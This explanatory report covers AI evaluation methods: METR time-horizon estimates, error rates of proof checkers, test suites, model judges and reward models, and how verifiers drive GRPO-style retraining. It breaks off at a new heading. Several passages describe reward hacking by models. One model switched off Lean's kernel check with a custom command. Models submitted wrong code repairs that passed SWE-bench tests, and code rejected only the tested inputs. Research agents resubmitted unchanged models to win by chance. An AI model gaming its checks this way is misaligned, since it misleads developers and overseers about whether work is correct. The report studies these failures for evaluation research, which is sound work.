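The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, though people often take it to be how long the model can work on its own. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success can also vary between tasks of the same length, so the horizon doesn't mean an even chance on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them,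 always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every 212 days since 2019 (95% interval 171 to 249), reaching 59 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model's 80% horizon was only about 15 minutes, but 80% horizons had also doubled every 213 days.

### How firm the readings are

In January 2026 METR expanded the set to 228 tasks, corrected or removed some faulty ones, and tested 14 models again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports the old and new horizons, in minutes, with 95% intervals:

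| Model | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The models hadn't changed, so the differences come mostly from the tasks and from chance. METR also moved to different testing software, but that had little effect. Because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose, the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

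The new set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had human timings for only five of them and estimated the rest. These long tasks matter most for the newest models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Cotra thought that prediction was much too low, but warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally.

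In March 2026 METR's Alexander Barry tested how much the horizon estimates depend on choices in the analysis. METR had just fixed a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models, and the fix lowered some of them by 20%. Barry found that fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

When Barry changed Opus 4.6's record so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the record had improved. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there make the fitted curve flatter, and a flatter curve can fall to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures the curve is steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubles, to more than two hours. The horizon of the strongest models therefore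 depends partly on their mistakes on tasks that take a person a few minutes.

Barry also left out the roughly 15% of tasks that METR has made public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6 dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a few long research tasks that involve optimizing code or models, which Opus 4.6 does especially well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them, so Barry attributed the drop to how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

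Barry was least sure about the task lengths. About 80% of single human timings fall within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. In noisy data, the largest values tend to be overestimates, so many of the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR assumes. Correcting for this might lower the 50% horizons of the best models by around 30%, though Barry could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. Most of the alternatives stayed inside METR's intervals, mainly because those intervals are wide.

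By then the expanded set was "nearly saturated", according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." The longest tasks in the set take about 30 hours. When a model succeeds on most of them, its results provide almost no information about where the 50% point lies, so the same ability could produce an estimate of 20 hours or 60.

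### What the critics dispute

METR's graph is one of the best-known charts in AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that people often share it to suggest that models may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Critics argue that the tasks can't support that conclusion, and METR agrees with some of their points.

One complaint is that each new record depends on a few tasks near the limit of what models can do. Kwa concedes that single measurements are imprecise, and wrote that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He replies that the paper set out to measure the rate of growth. If every length were wrong by the same factor, all the points on the graph would move up or down together and the doubling time would stay the same.

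An outside reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), supports him. It took account of failed human attempts and uncertain timings, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change them by a factor of 2.3, or about five months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. That matters for comparing two models but little for forecasting the next decade.

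The defense fails if the error grows with task length. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that most of the long tasks have no human timings, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises the related possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, and has asked for the data to check.

Critics also worry that companies can prepare for the test. METR keeps most of its tasks private, but it has published examples and described the subjects, so a developer could train a model on similar exercises. Barry's comparison of public and private tasks could reveal memorized answers but not this kind of preparation, which Kwa accepts is difficult to avoid. Any task that a program can grade can also be used for training, so METR would have to invent more realistic exercises than the companies do.

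The tasks are also tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear goals or the need to coordinate with others. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks of the same length, each additional point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. When they split the tasks into messier and tidier groups, success had risen at similar rates in both. This is evidence that moderate messiness doesn't slow progress, but they had no very messy tasks.

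The human times depend on who does the work. Contractors hired by METR to fix problems in its own software took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Models performed about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the staff's times predicted, so a two-hour horizon is closer to two hours of a newcomer's work than of an experienced employee's. Horizons vary even more with the kind of work. According to Kwa, they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model has to use a computer by looking at the screen.

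Some forecasters use scores from the Epoch index to estimate horizons that METR can't measure. Ho and colleagues found that the formula exp(3.69C − 4.58), where C is the index score, predicted METR's horizons in minutes fairly well (R² = 0.85). For GPT-5 it gives about three hours, which is between METR's two readings. But an error of only 0.2 in C can double the result. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such conversions with figures that OpenAI and Google reported for work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap probably comes from applying the formula to models outside those it was fitted to, and some from comparing tidy tasks with real work.

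Finally, equal steps on METR's graph may not be equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) used item response theory to estimate how hard each of the 228 tasks was for 26 models, then compared that difficulty with how long the task takes people. Longer tasks were generally harder, but those between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The paper's curve relating difficulty to human time predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than a straight line did, and it changed the horizons most for models from the GPT-4 period.

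They also plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them into human time. After rescaling, these were almost identical to METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's graph may therefore be a good record of how ability has grown on this set of tasks, even where its labels in minutes and hours are wrong. The relation between time and difficulty may not stay the same for tasks longer than those METR has tested.

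METR published evaluations with longer tasks on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities needed for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include some that would take people far longer than any in the old set, and others that are more open-ended. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. In one judgment task, the models had to design new tests for AI models, and METR's researchers graded the designs and found none of them useful.

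## Automatic verifiers and the errors they make

METR's researchers graded those test designs themselves. People can do that for one experiment, but developers who train a model or run a large leaderboard need verdicts constantly. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of automatic grading, notes that human graders are slow and expensive and often disagree. Automatic verifiers therefore do most of the grading. They range from programs that check every line of a proof to models that give an opinion. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks them in roughly that order, with formal proof checkers at the top and model opinion at the bottom.

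### Two error rates

A verifier can accept a wrong answer (a *false positive*) or reject a right one (a *false negative*). The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of right answers it rejects.

Both rates can be fairly low while most of the accepted answers are wrong. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers to hard problems and 50 of them are right. A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones will accept 45 right answers and 95 wrong ones. Only 45 of the 140 accepted answers are right, or 32%, even though 90% of the verifier's verdicts were correct. In general,

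share of accepted answers that are right = p(1 − β) / (p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α)

where p is the share of all answers that are right, α is the false-positive rate and β is the false-negative rate. If half the answers had been right, the same verifier's accepted answers would be 90% right. To reach 90% when only 5% are right, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.5%.

Testers who know both rates can correct a model's overall score. In the example, the verifier accepts 14% of answers, and (0.14 − α)/(1 − α − β) recovers the true 5%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds error rates into the estimate in a similar way, and notes that most testers either treat a model judge's verdicts as the truth or rely on rough fixes, such as asking the judge several times. The correction is sensitive to errors in the assumed rates. If the testers believed the false-positive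 rate was 8% instead of 10%, they would get 7.3% instead of 5%. The correction also doesn't show which of the 140 accepted answers are right.

### Proof checkers

The strictest verifiers check mathematical proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, normally by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, the most prominent language for such proofs, an author writes a statement and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to confirm that the statement matches what they meant.

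On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was 17 million lines long. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement, and several proof checkers had accepted the proof.

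Somebody had to read the statement being proved, though not the 17 million lines. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces this two-line statement. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The definition of the zeta function comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described this formal statement more than a year earlier, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

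Checking the proof took much less computation than finding it. One independent checker took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another took just over three minutes on 64. Sutherland estimates that anyone whose computer has about 100 GB of memory can repeat the main check.

Other statements are much harder to check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake is harmless, since no proof of a false statement would pass, but a mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. The post also discusses AI-written code for the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have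 checked them all carefully.

Sometimes the formal theorem is not the one in the paper. OpenAI released 290 mathematics papers with Lean code in October 2026, and according to Xena, the code for about 38 of them doesn't state the main result. In one case, the paper proves a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code is a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code always covered the main result, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did. Benchmarks have the same problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites an audit of five formal benchmarks that found some statements so empty that proving them meant nothing, and others that nobody could prove.

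The checker can also have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that AI models found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers during 2026. Lean's developers responded by encouraging more independent checkers, and Breitner wrote one with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem. Breitner had not seen an AI agent exploit such a bug without being asked to. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a model to cheat, and it passed one Lean task by adding a custom command that switched off the kernel's check. The communities ruled out such tricks for the Riemann hypothesis by checking an exported copy of the proof, which no code in the original files could affect.

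### Matching a known answer

Many questions have a known answer, though few come with a formal proof. The verifier extracts the final answer from the model's response, puts it in a standard form and compares it with an answer key. This takes almost no compute per response, but someone has to work out the right answer beforehand. The verifier doesn't check the reasoning, so it accepts correct guesses.

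These verifiers mostly fail by rejecting right answers. A crude one treats "0.5" as wrong when the key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi report that on mathematics questions, at least 99% of the answers such programs accepted were right, but the programs accepted only 86 to 93% of the right answers. On general science questions, they accepted only 35 to 58% of the right answers. When researchers rewrote correct answers in mathematically identical forms, four setups of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them, depending on their settings. Two models of equal ability could therefore get different scores if one writes its answers more conventionally.

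A lenient checker can instead accept wrong answers. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) tested math-verify, a popular checker, on 40 right responses and 60 wrong ones. It accepted all the right responses, but also 10 wrong ones that mentioned the correct number without giving it as the final answer. A stricter checker judged all 100 responses correctly, but it could extract an answer from only 76, compared with 90 for math-verify. It would probably have rejected some right answers if the responses had been more varied.

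### Software tests

For code, the verifier is usually a set of tests like those in SWE-bench. These tests usually take little compute to run, but good ones take work to write, and tasks often have so few that incorrect programs pass. The tasks in MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, have an average of 3.1 tests each, while those in an extended version have 105.4.

Adding tests introduces new errors. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, examined 2,821 cases in which a program passed the original MBPP tests but failed the extended ones. In about 48% of these cases, weighted by how often each program appeared, the program was confirmed to be wrong.

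OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench had already shown that its tests reject some correct repairs and accept some wrong ones. Rajan measured the second kind of error by asking a model to write wrong repairs that would still pass. The first version of the audit found that 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (28.5%) accepted one, as did 4 of 16 tasks (25%) from R2E-Gym, a collection used for training. Other papers have repeated these figures, which were too high. Rajan later compared each supposedly wrong repair with the reference fix and found that, for three of the 14 SWE-bench Verified tasks, only the correct fix had passed. The corrected figures are 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%) for SWE-bench Verified and 2 to 4 of the 16 tasks for R2E-Gym.

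The rate also depends on the attacker. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 28 of the 49 tasks (57%) with a wrong repair when it was shown part of the reference fix. Without that help, the rate was 32%. The 49 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects, so these figures may not hold for the other ten.

Models also submit wrong repairs when nobody asks them to cheat, but estimates of how often vary widely. Rajan examined 1,344 passing repairs from the leaderboard of a newer benchmark, DeepSWE 1.1, and confirmed 12 (0.9%) as wrong. Another project rejected 43.5% of passing runs on the same benchmark. The two looked at different models and runs, but much of the gap probably comes from the standard of proof. Rajan counted a repair as wrong only if it broke a requirement stated in the task and three separate model reviews agreed, so 0.9% is a minimum.

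Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents*, measured both kinds of error in SWE-Gym, a large collection of training tasks built like SWE-bench. Two AI models looked for tests that were too strict, and the researchers counted an error only if the tests rejected an actual alternative repair that followed the bug report. They found such errors in 55% of 2,001 tasks. On the tasks that survived the audit, 26.1% of the distinct repairs that passed the tests were wrong, each confirmed by running a counterexample.

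Models wrote most of these verdicts, but the repaired tasks provide an independent check. When the researchers added the missing requirements to the task descriptions, a small model succeeded on an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts per task, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. On one task, adding a single sentence raised its successes from zero to seven. In a sample of the original tasks, 74% of those the model never solved had an overly strict test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Developers who take a zero success rate as a sign of difficulty will therefore often mistake a broken task for a hard one.

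### Model judges and rubrics

An essay or a piece of medical advice can't be checked against an answer key or by running a program. Developers can instead have another language model judge it, given the original request and often a rubric. A rubric for medical advice might include a point for telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance. The judge returns a score or a verdict on each criterion. Each judgment takes at least one model call, which costs much more than comparing two numbers but far less than paying a doctor to do the grading.

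Language models used as judges tend to accept too many wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, while a program that matched answers accepted none. Some judges also accepted responses with no content. When the response was only a single symbol or an opening such as "Thought Process:", Llama-3-70B accepted it 80.6% of the time on average, and OpenAI's o1 did so 6.0% of the time. Both models are old, but Gupta and Joshi warn that larger judges are not reliably safer.

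Judges make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of asking several of them. In one study, the votes of nine leading models carried about as much information as two independent votes. A good judge can't make up for a bad rubric. If the rubric leaves out a dangerous drug interaction, advice that ignores it can still get full marks.

Rajan's audit shows that a model judge can make many errors when it reads code without running it. Rajan had a model write additional tests for the flawed tasks, and 65 of 105 tests failed on the reference fix. A model judge then decided whether each new test would catch a known wrong repair. Among the tests the judge approved, Rajan could check 61 by running them, and only 31 worked. In one run, the judge marked seven of eight flawed tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

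### Reward models

A reward model takes a request and an answer and returns a single number. Developers train it on pairs of answers to give a higher score to the one people preferred. Collecting the preferences is expensive, but scoring a new answer is fast. The model can only learn what those people noticed. If they preferred confident answers and missed the errors in them, the reward model will probably score confident errors highly. Its criteria are harder to inspect than a written rubric because they exist only in the network's weights.

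Developers choose a threshold score above which an answer is accepted. A higher threshold lets through fewer wrong answers but rejects more right ones. The table gives error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected from several studies. Its last column applies the formula above when only 5% of answers are right. For the rubrics, each "answer" is a verdict on one criterion.

| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accepted answers that are right |
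|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matching, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 100% |
| Model judge, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 12% |
| Weak judge, medical rubrics | 10.3% | 6.8% | 32% |
| Weak judge, science rubrics | 19.8% | 4.4% | 20% |
| Reward model for mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 62% |

The reward model rejects about four in ten right answers, but the answers it accepts are far more likely to be right than those the judges accept. When right answers are rare, the false-positive rate matters most. The comparison is rough because the studies used different questions, and the wrong answers in the reward model's test were artificially altered versions that may not resemble a model's real mistakes.

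### Sampling until something passes

A developer with a verifier can let a model try a problem repeatedly and keep the first answer that passes. If the verifier is perfect, a model that is right 5% of the time has a 79% chance of finding a right answer within 30 attempts, and a 99% chance within 100.

With the verifier from the first example, each attempt has a 14% chance of being accepted, and an accepted answer has a 32% chance of being right. The chance of getting a right answer within n attempts is 0.32 × (1 − 0.86ⁿ), which is 4.5% after one attempt, 25% after ten and almost 32% after thirty. More attempts raise the chance that some answer is accepted, but not the chance that an accepted answer is right. A model that is right half the time would do better with a single attempt and no verifier.

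*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl et al., 2024) studies this limit on coding problems whose tests let some wrong programs through. Earlier work had found that the share of tasks with at least one right answer keeps growing predictably as models make more attempts, which suggested that a weak model could compensate with enough computing power. That works only if the verifier can tell the right answer from the wrong ones. Zhang summarizes the result by saying that false positives set a limit that more computing power cannot raise.

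The calculation above assumes that every problem is equally hard and that errors occur at random. In practice, a test suite that accepts a wrong program once will accept it every time. Repeated sampling will therefore nearly always return a wrong program on a task where the model's most common mistake passes the tests, though it may work perfectly on a task with thorough tests. Proof checkers have a false-positive rate close to zero, provided the statement is correct, so a developer can let a model search for a proof for as long as the budget lasts.

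### Whether checking is easier than producing

Automatic verifiers depend on answers being easier to check than to find. In the 2025 blog post *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that this is true of many tasks, and that it will decide what AI learns to do. By his "law", the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve but a moment to check. The Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case. It has been open since 1859, but a computer could check a formal proof of it in minutes.

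NOTA6's Chinese summary of Wei's post (2026) lists five conditions that make a task verifiable. There is an objective right answer, a check takes seconds, many answers can be checked at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and the score can rank answers as well as pass or fail them. People can also make a task meet these conditions, for example by writing an answer key or a set of tests. Wei accepts that some tasks are harder to check than to do. Checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a scientific hypothesis that takes a minute to propose can take years to test. For other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, checking the answer takes about as much effort as finding it.

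Another of Wei's examples, a website like Instagram, is less convincing. Wei says that it takes a team years to build but anyone can check whether it works by clicking around. Clicking around shows only that the site works for those clicks. In one of Rajan's attacks on a coding benchmark, a model had to write a security option that rejects dangerous arguments, but its code rejected only the two arguments in the tests. Verifying that software is safe requires ruling out failures on untested inputs, which can be harder than writing the software. Wei's argument is strongest for tasks where one short check shows whether the whole answer is correct.

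Checking also gets harder as models improve. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier with no answer key that caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain look more like right answers. The verifier also rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and only 0.6% of right answers to the easiest quarter. Still, Zhang cites a test in which model judges were good at spotting unambiguous cheating in code.

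Dorner and colleagues proved in 2024 that a model judge can save only a limited amount of human work. Suppose that, without a judge, testers would need people to label 1,000 answers to measure a model's accuracy precisely enough. According to Zhang's account of the proof, if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, the testers still need at least 500 labels, whatever statistical correction they apply to the judge's verdicts.

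To see why, suppose the model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge is right in 90% of its verdicts. Even if the judge rejects all the wrong answers, which are 10% of the total, its errors mean that it also rejects an equal number of right answers, so half of its rejections are wrong. The limit matters most for the newest models, because developers often have no better model to judge them. A judge that has an answer key or can run the code may escape the limit, since its verdicts can then be more accurate than the model's answers.

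## How scores and verifiers guide retraining

Developers also use verifiers to improve models. In the usual training loop, a model answers a large set of problems, a verifier grades the answers, and training makes answers like the accepted ones more likely. The developer then tests the new version on problems it hasn't trained on, and keeps it only if it does better than the previous version. The next round starts from the better of the two.

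The attraction is that nobody has to write out model solutions. The developer needs only problems and a way to check the answers.

### Fine-tuning on accepted answers

Researchers first used this kind of loop for games, under the name *expert iteration*. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) taught a program to play Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. A neural network suggested moves quickly, and a slow search simulated 10,000 continuations to find better ones. They trained the network to imitate the search, then used the improved network to decide which moves the search should examine. The search won 97% of its games against the same search without a network, while an unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. AlphaGo Zero learned in much the same way.

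A language model can replace the search by writing several answers, as long as a verifier can pick out the good ones. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and 9,741 multiple-choice questions that call for common sense. They had the answer key but almost no written reasoning. Each round had five steps:

1. The model sees ten worked examples, then answers every question, writing out its reasoning first.
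2. A program keeps the responses whose final answer matches the key.
3. The model tries each failed question again with the correct answer as a hint. If it now reaches that answer, the program keeps the reasoning and deletes the hint.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on all the responses they kept. (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts.)
5. The new model starts the next round.

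The retrained model answered 72.5% of new questions correctly, compared with 60.0% for the same model fine-tuned to give answers without reasoning. A version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger scored 73.0%. Without the hints, the retrained model scored 68.8%, because questions it always failed added nothing to the training set.

The answer key checks only the final choice, and each question has five options, so about one random guess in five passes. When Zelikman and colleagues tried to collect more data by making the model's choices more random, the model reached more right answers through bad reasoning. In the arithmetic experiments, training on such answers gradually turned the written steps into nonsense. The loop also needs a model that sometimes succeeds, and the older GPT-2 could not get started even on arithmetic.

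In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) applied a similar loop to Google's larger PaLM 2 models. They sampled 32 answers to each mathematics problem and kept at most ten correct ones, so that easy problems would not dominate the training data. They left out the hints, which had produced too many right answers with wrong reasoning. Training on the models' own accepted solutions worked better than training on solutions written by people, even when each set had only one solution per problem.

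Their results also show why the loop needs a test on separate problems. Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily with every round, but most of the gain on new mathematics problems came in the first round, and accuracy on new programming problems fell in the second. Singh and colleagues suspect the models had begun to overfit, which means learning the particular training problems instead of a general skill.

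### Reinforcement learning with groups of answers

In the methods above, a rejected answer has no effect on the model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can also make rejected answers less likely. A common way to do this is *group-relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It compares each answer with other answers to the same problem:

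1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem. DeepSeek used 64, and other researchers often use 8.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward r, here 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. (DeepSeek's first experiments used scores from a reward model instead.)
3. Each answer receives a weight, called its advantage: A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).
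4. Training makes every token in an answer more likely if the weight is positive and less likely if it is negative. Larger weights have more effect.
5. The updated model answers the next batch of problems.

Suppose the verifier accepts two answers out of eight. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each accepted answer gets a weight of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each rejected answer gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The eight weights add up to zero. *OR Else* (2026) points out that there is more than one convention for the standard deviation. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by seven instead of eight gives weights of +1.62 and −0.54.

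The weights depend only on the verdicts. If one of the two accepted answers is wrong, both still get +1.73, and training makes both more likely. If one of the six rejected answers is right, training still makes it less likely. Gupta and Joshi conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

The number of accepted answers matters a great deal:

| Accepted out of 8 | Weight of each accepted answer | Weight of each rejected answer |
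|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

An answer gets the largest positive weight, +2.65, when it is the only one the verifier accepts. That helps when the model has found a rare solution to a hard problem. But if the problem is beyond the model, the one accepted answer is probably a false positive, and it gets the same weight.

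When all eight answers get the same verdict, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 92% of its groups of eight contain no success, so training has little effect on the problems the model most needs to learn.

Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing gives extra influence to problems on which nearly all answers get the same verdict. Omitting the division reduces the weight of a lone success from 2.65 to 1.75 times that of a success in an evenly split group. This removes the bias, but the model then learns less from its rare successes on hard problems.

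GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same weight, so if a correct solution includes useless steps, training reinforces them too. In DeepSeek's experiments, scoring each reasoning step separately worked better. GRPO also did better than training only on accepted answers, but in that comparison it learned from a reward model's graded scores, while the simpler method used only whether each answer was right or wrong.

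### Choosing data and settings by benchmark

In a slower loop around the training itself, developers use benchmark scores to choose the data, the settings and the version to keep, as Lambert describes. They can't afford to train a large model for every option, so they try the options on small models and assume that the ranking will hold for large ones.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested that assumption. They used models trained on 25 collections of text, with several model sizes for each collection. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the one that gave the better small model also gave the better billion-parameter model. They call the share of correct predictions *decision accuracy*, which would be 50% for random choices.

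They then looked for a way to predict, with little compute, which benchmarks support good decisions. A benchmark's *signal* is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the models' average score. Its *noise* is how much one model's score varies between versions saved near the end of training, again divided by the average. Suppose models score from 30% to 36% with an average of 33%, and the saved versions of one model vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The signal is 0.18, the noise is 0.015, and their ratio is 12.

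Neither number was much use by itself, but their ratio correlated strongly with decision accuracy (R = 0.79). A benchmark with a wide spread of scores can still be too noisy to rank the models. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, one model's score varied within a range of 1.7 points over its last 30 saved versions. A developer who compared two models by their final versions could easily pick the wrong one.

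Using more questions did not always improve decision accuracy, which was 2.6 points higher with only the 16 best of MMLU's 57 subjects than with all of them. Some of the other subjects had faulty answer keys. Of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, half were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Averaging each model's score over several saved versions added 2.4 points to decision accuracy on the combined set of 30 benchmarks.

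The largest improvements came from changing what the benchmark measures. Small models fail nearly all hard problems, so their accuracy is close to zero whatever they trained on, but they differ in how much probability they assign to the correct answer. Heineman and colleagues therefore measured the negative logarithm of that probability per byte of text, a form of prediction loss. For models with 150 million parameters, this raised decision accuracy from 51%, barely above chance, to 90% on a set of mathematics problems, and from 68% to 95% on the programming exercises in MBPP.

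This is good evidence that prediction loss on the right text can guide early decisions, even though it is a poor measure of a finished model. The study tested whether results from small and large models agree on the same benchmark, and a benchmark that consistently rewards the wrong thing could easily pass that test. The large models also had only about a billion parameters, far fewer than commercial ones.

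### AI agents that run the loop

AI agents can now do much of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests, in small open models. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier results, proposed a training method and wrote a short description of it. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then scored the result and posted it for the other agents.

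The agents tried to raise a score built from three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated what fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the new method had closed. They took the geometric mean of these fractions so that an agent could not succeed by improving on only some of the tests. A method that closes 60%, 50% and 0% of the gaps scores zero, while one that closes 40%, 40% and 30% scores 36%. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities and kept one benchmark secret from the agents.

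On all ten problems, the agents' best method improved the model's score on the secret benchmark. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the models mostly behaved better in simulated conversations that the agents had not used as a score. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimize a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

The agents' best methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, though the paper acknowledges that the comparison was uneven. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so was probably partly due to luck. The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope that chance would give it a better score, and one such resubmission reached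 the top three on its leaderboard. AlphaGo Zero's 55% rule protected against the same kind of random gain.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It raised the model's score on a simulated behavior audit to 65% in about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples. The version Anthropic released scored 72%. However, Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for that same audit, so this result is weaker evidence than the results on secret benchmarks in the main study.

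All of this worked because the failures were already easy to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of the research needed to make AI safe is hard to check. Agents doing this research could produce convincing work with errors that neither they nor people notice, and developers would wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

### Whether training adds new abilities

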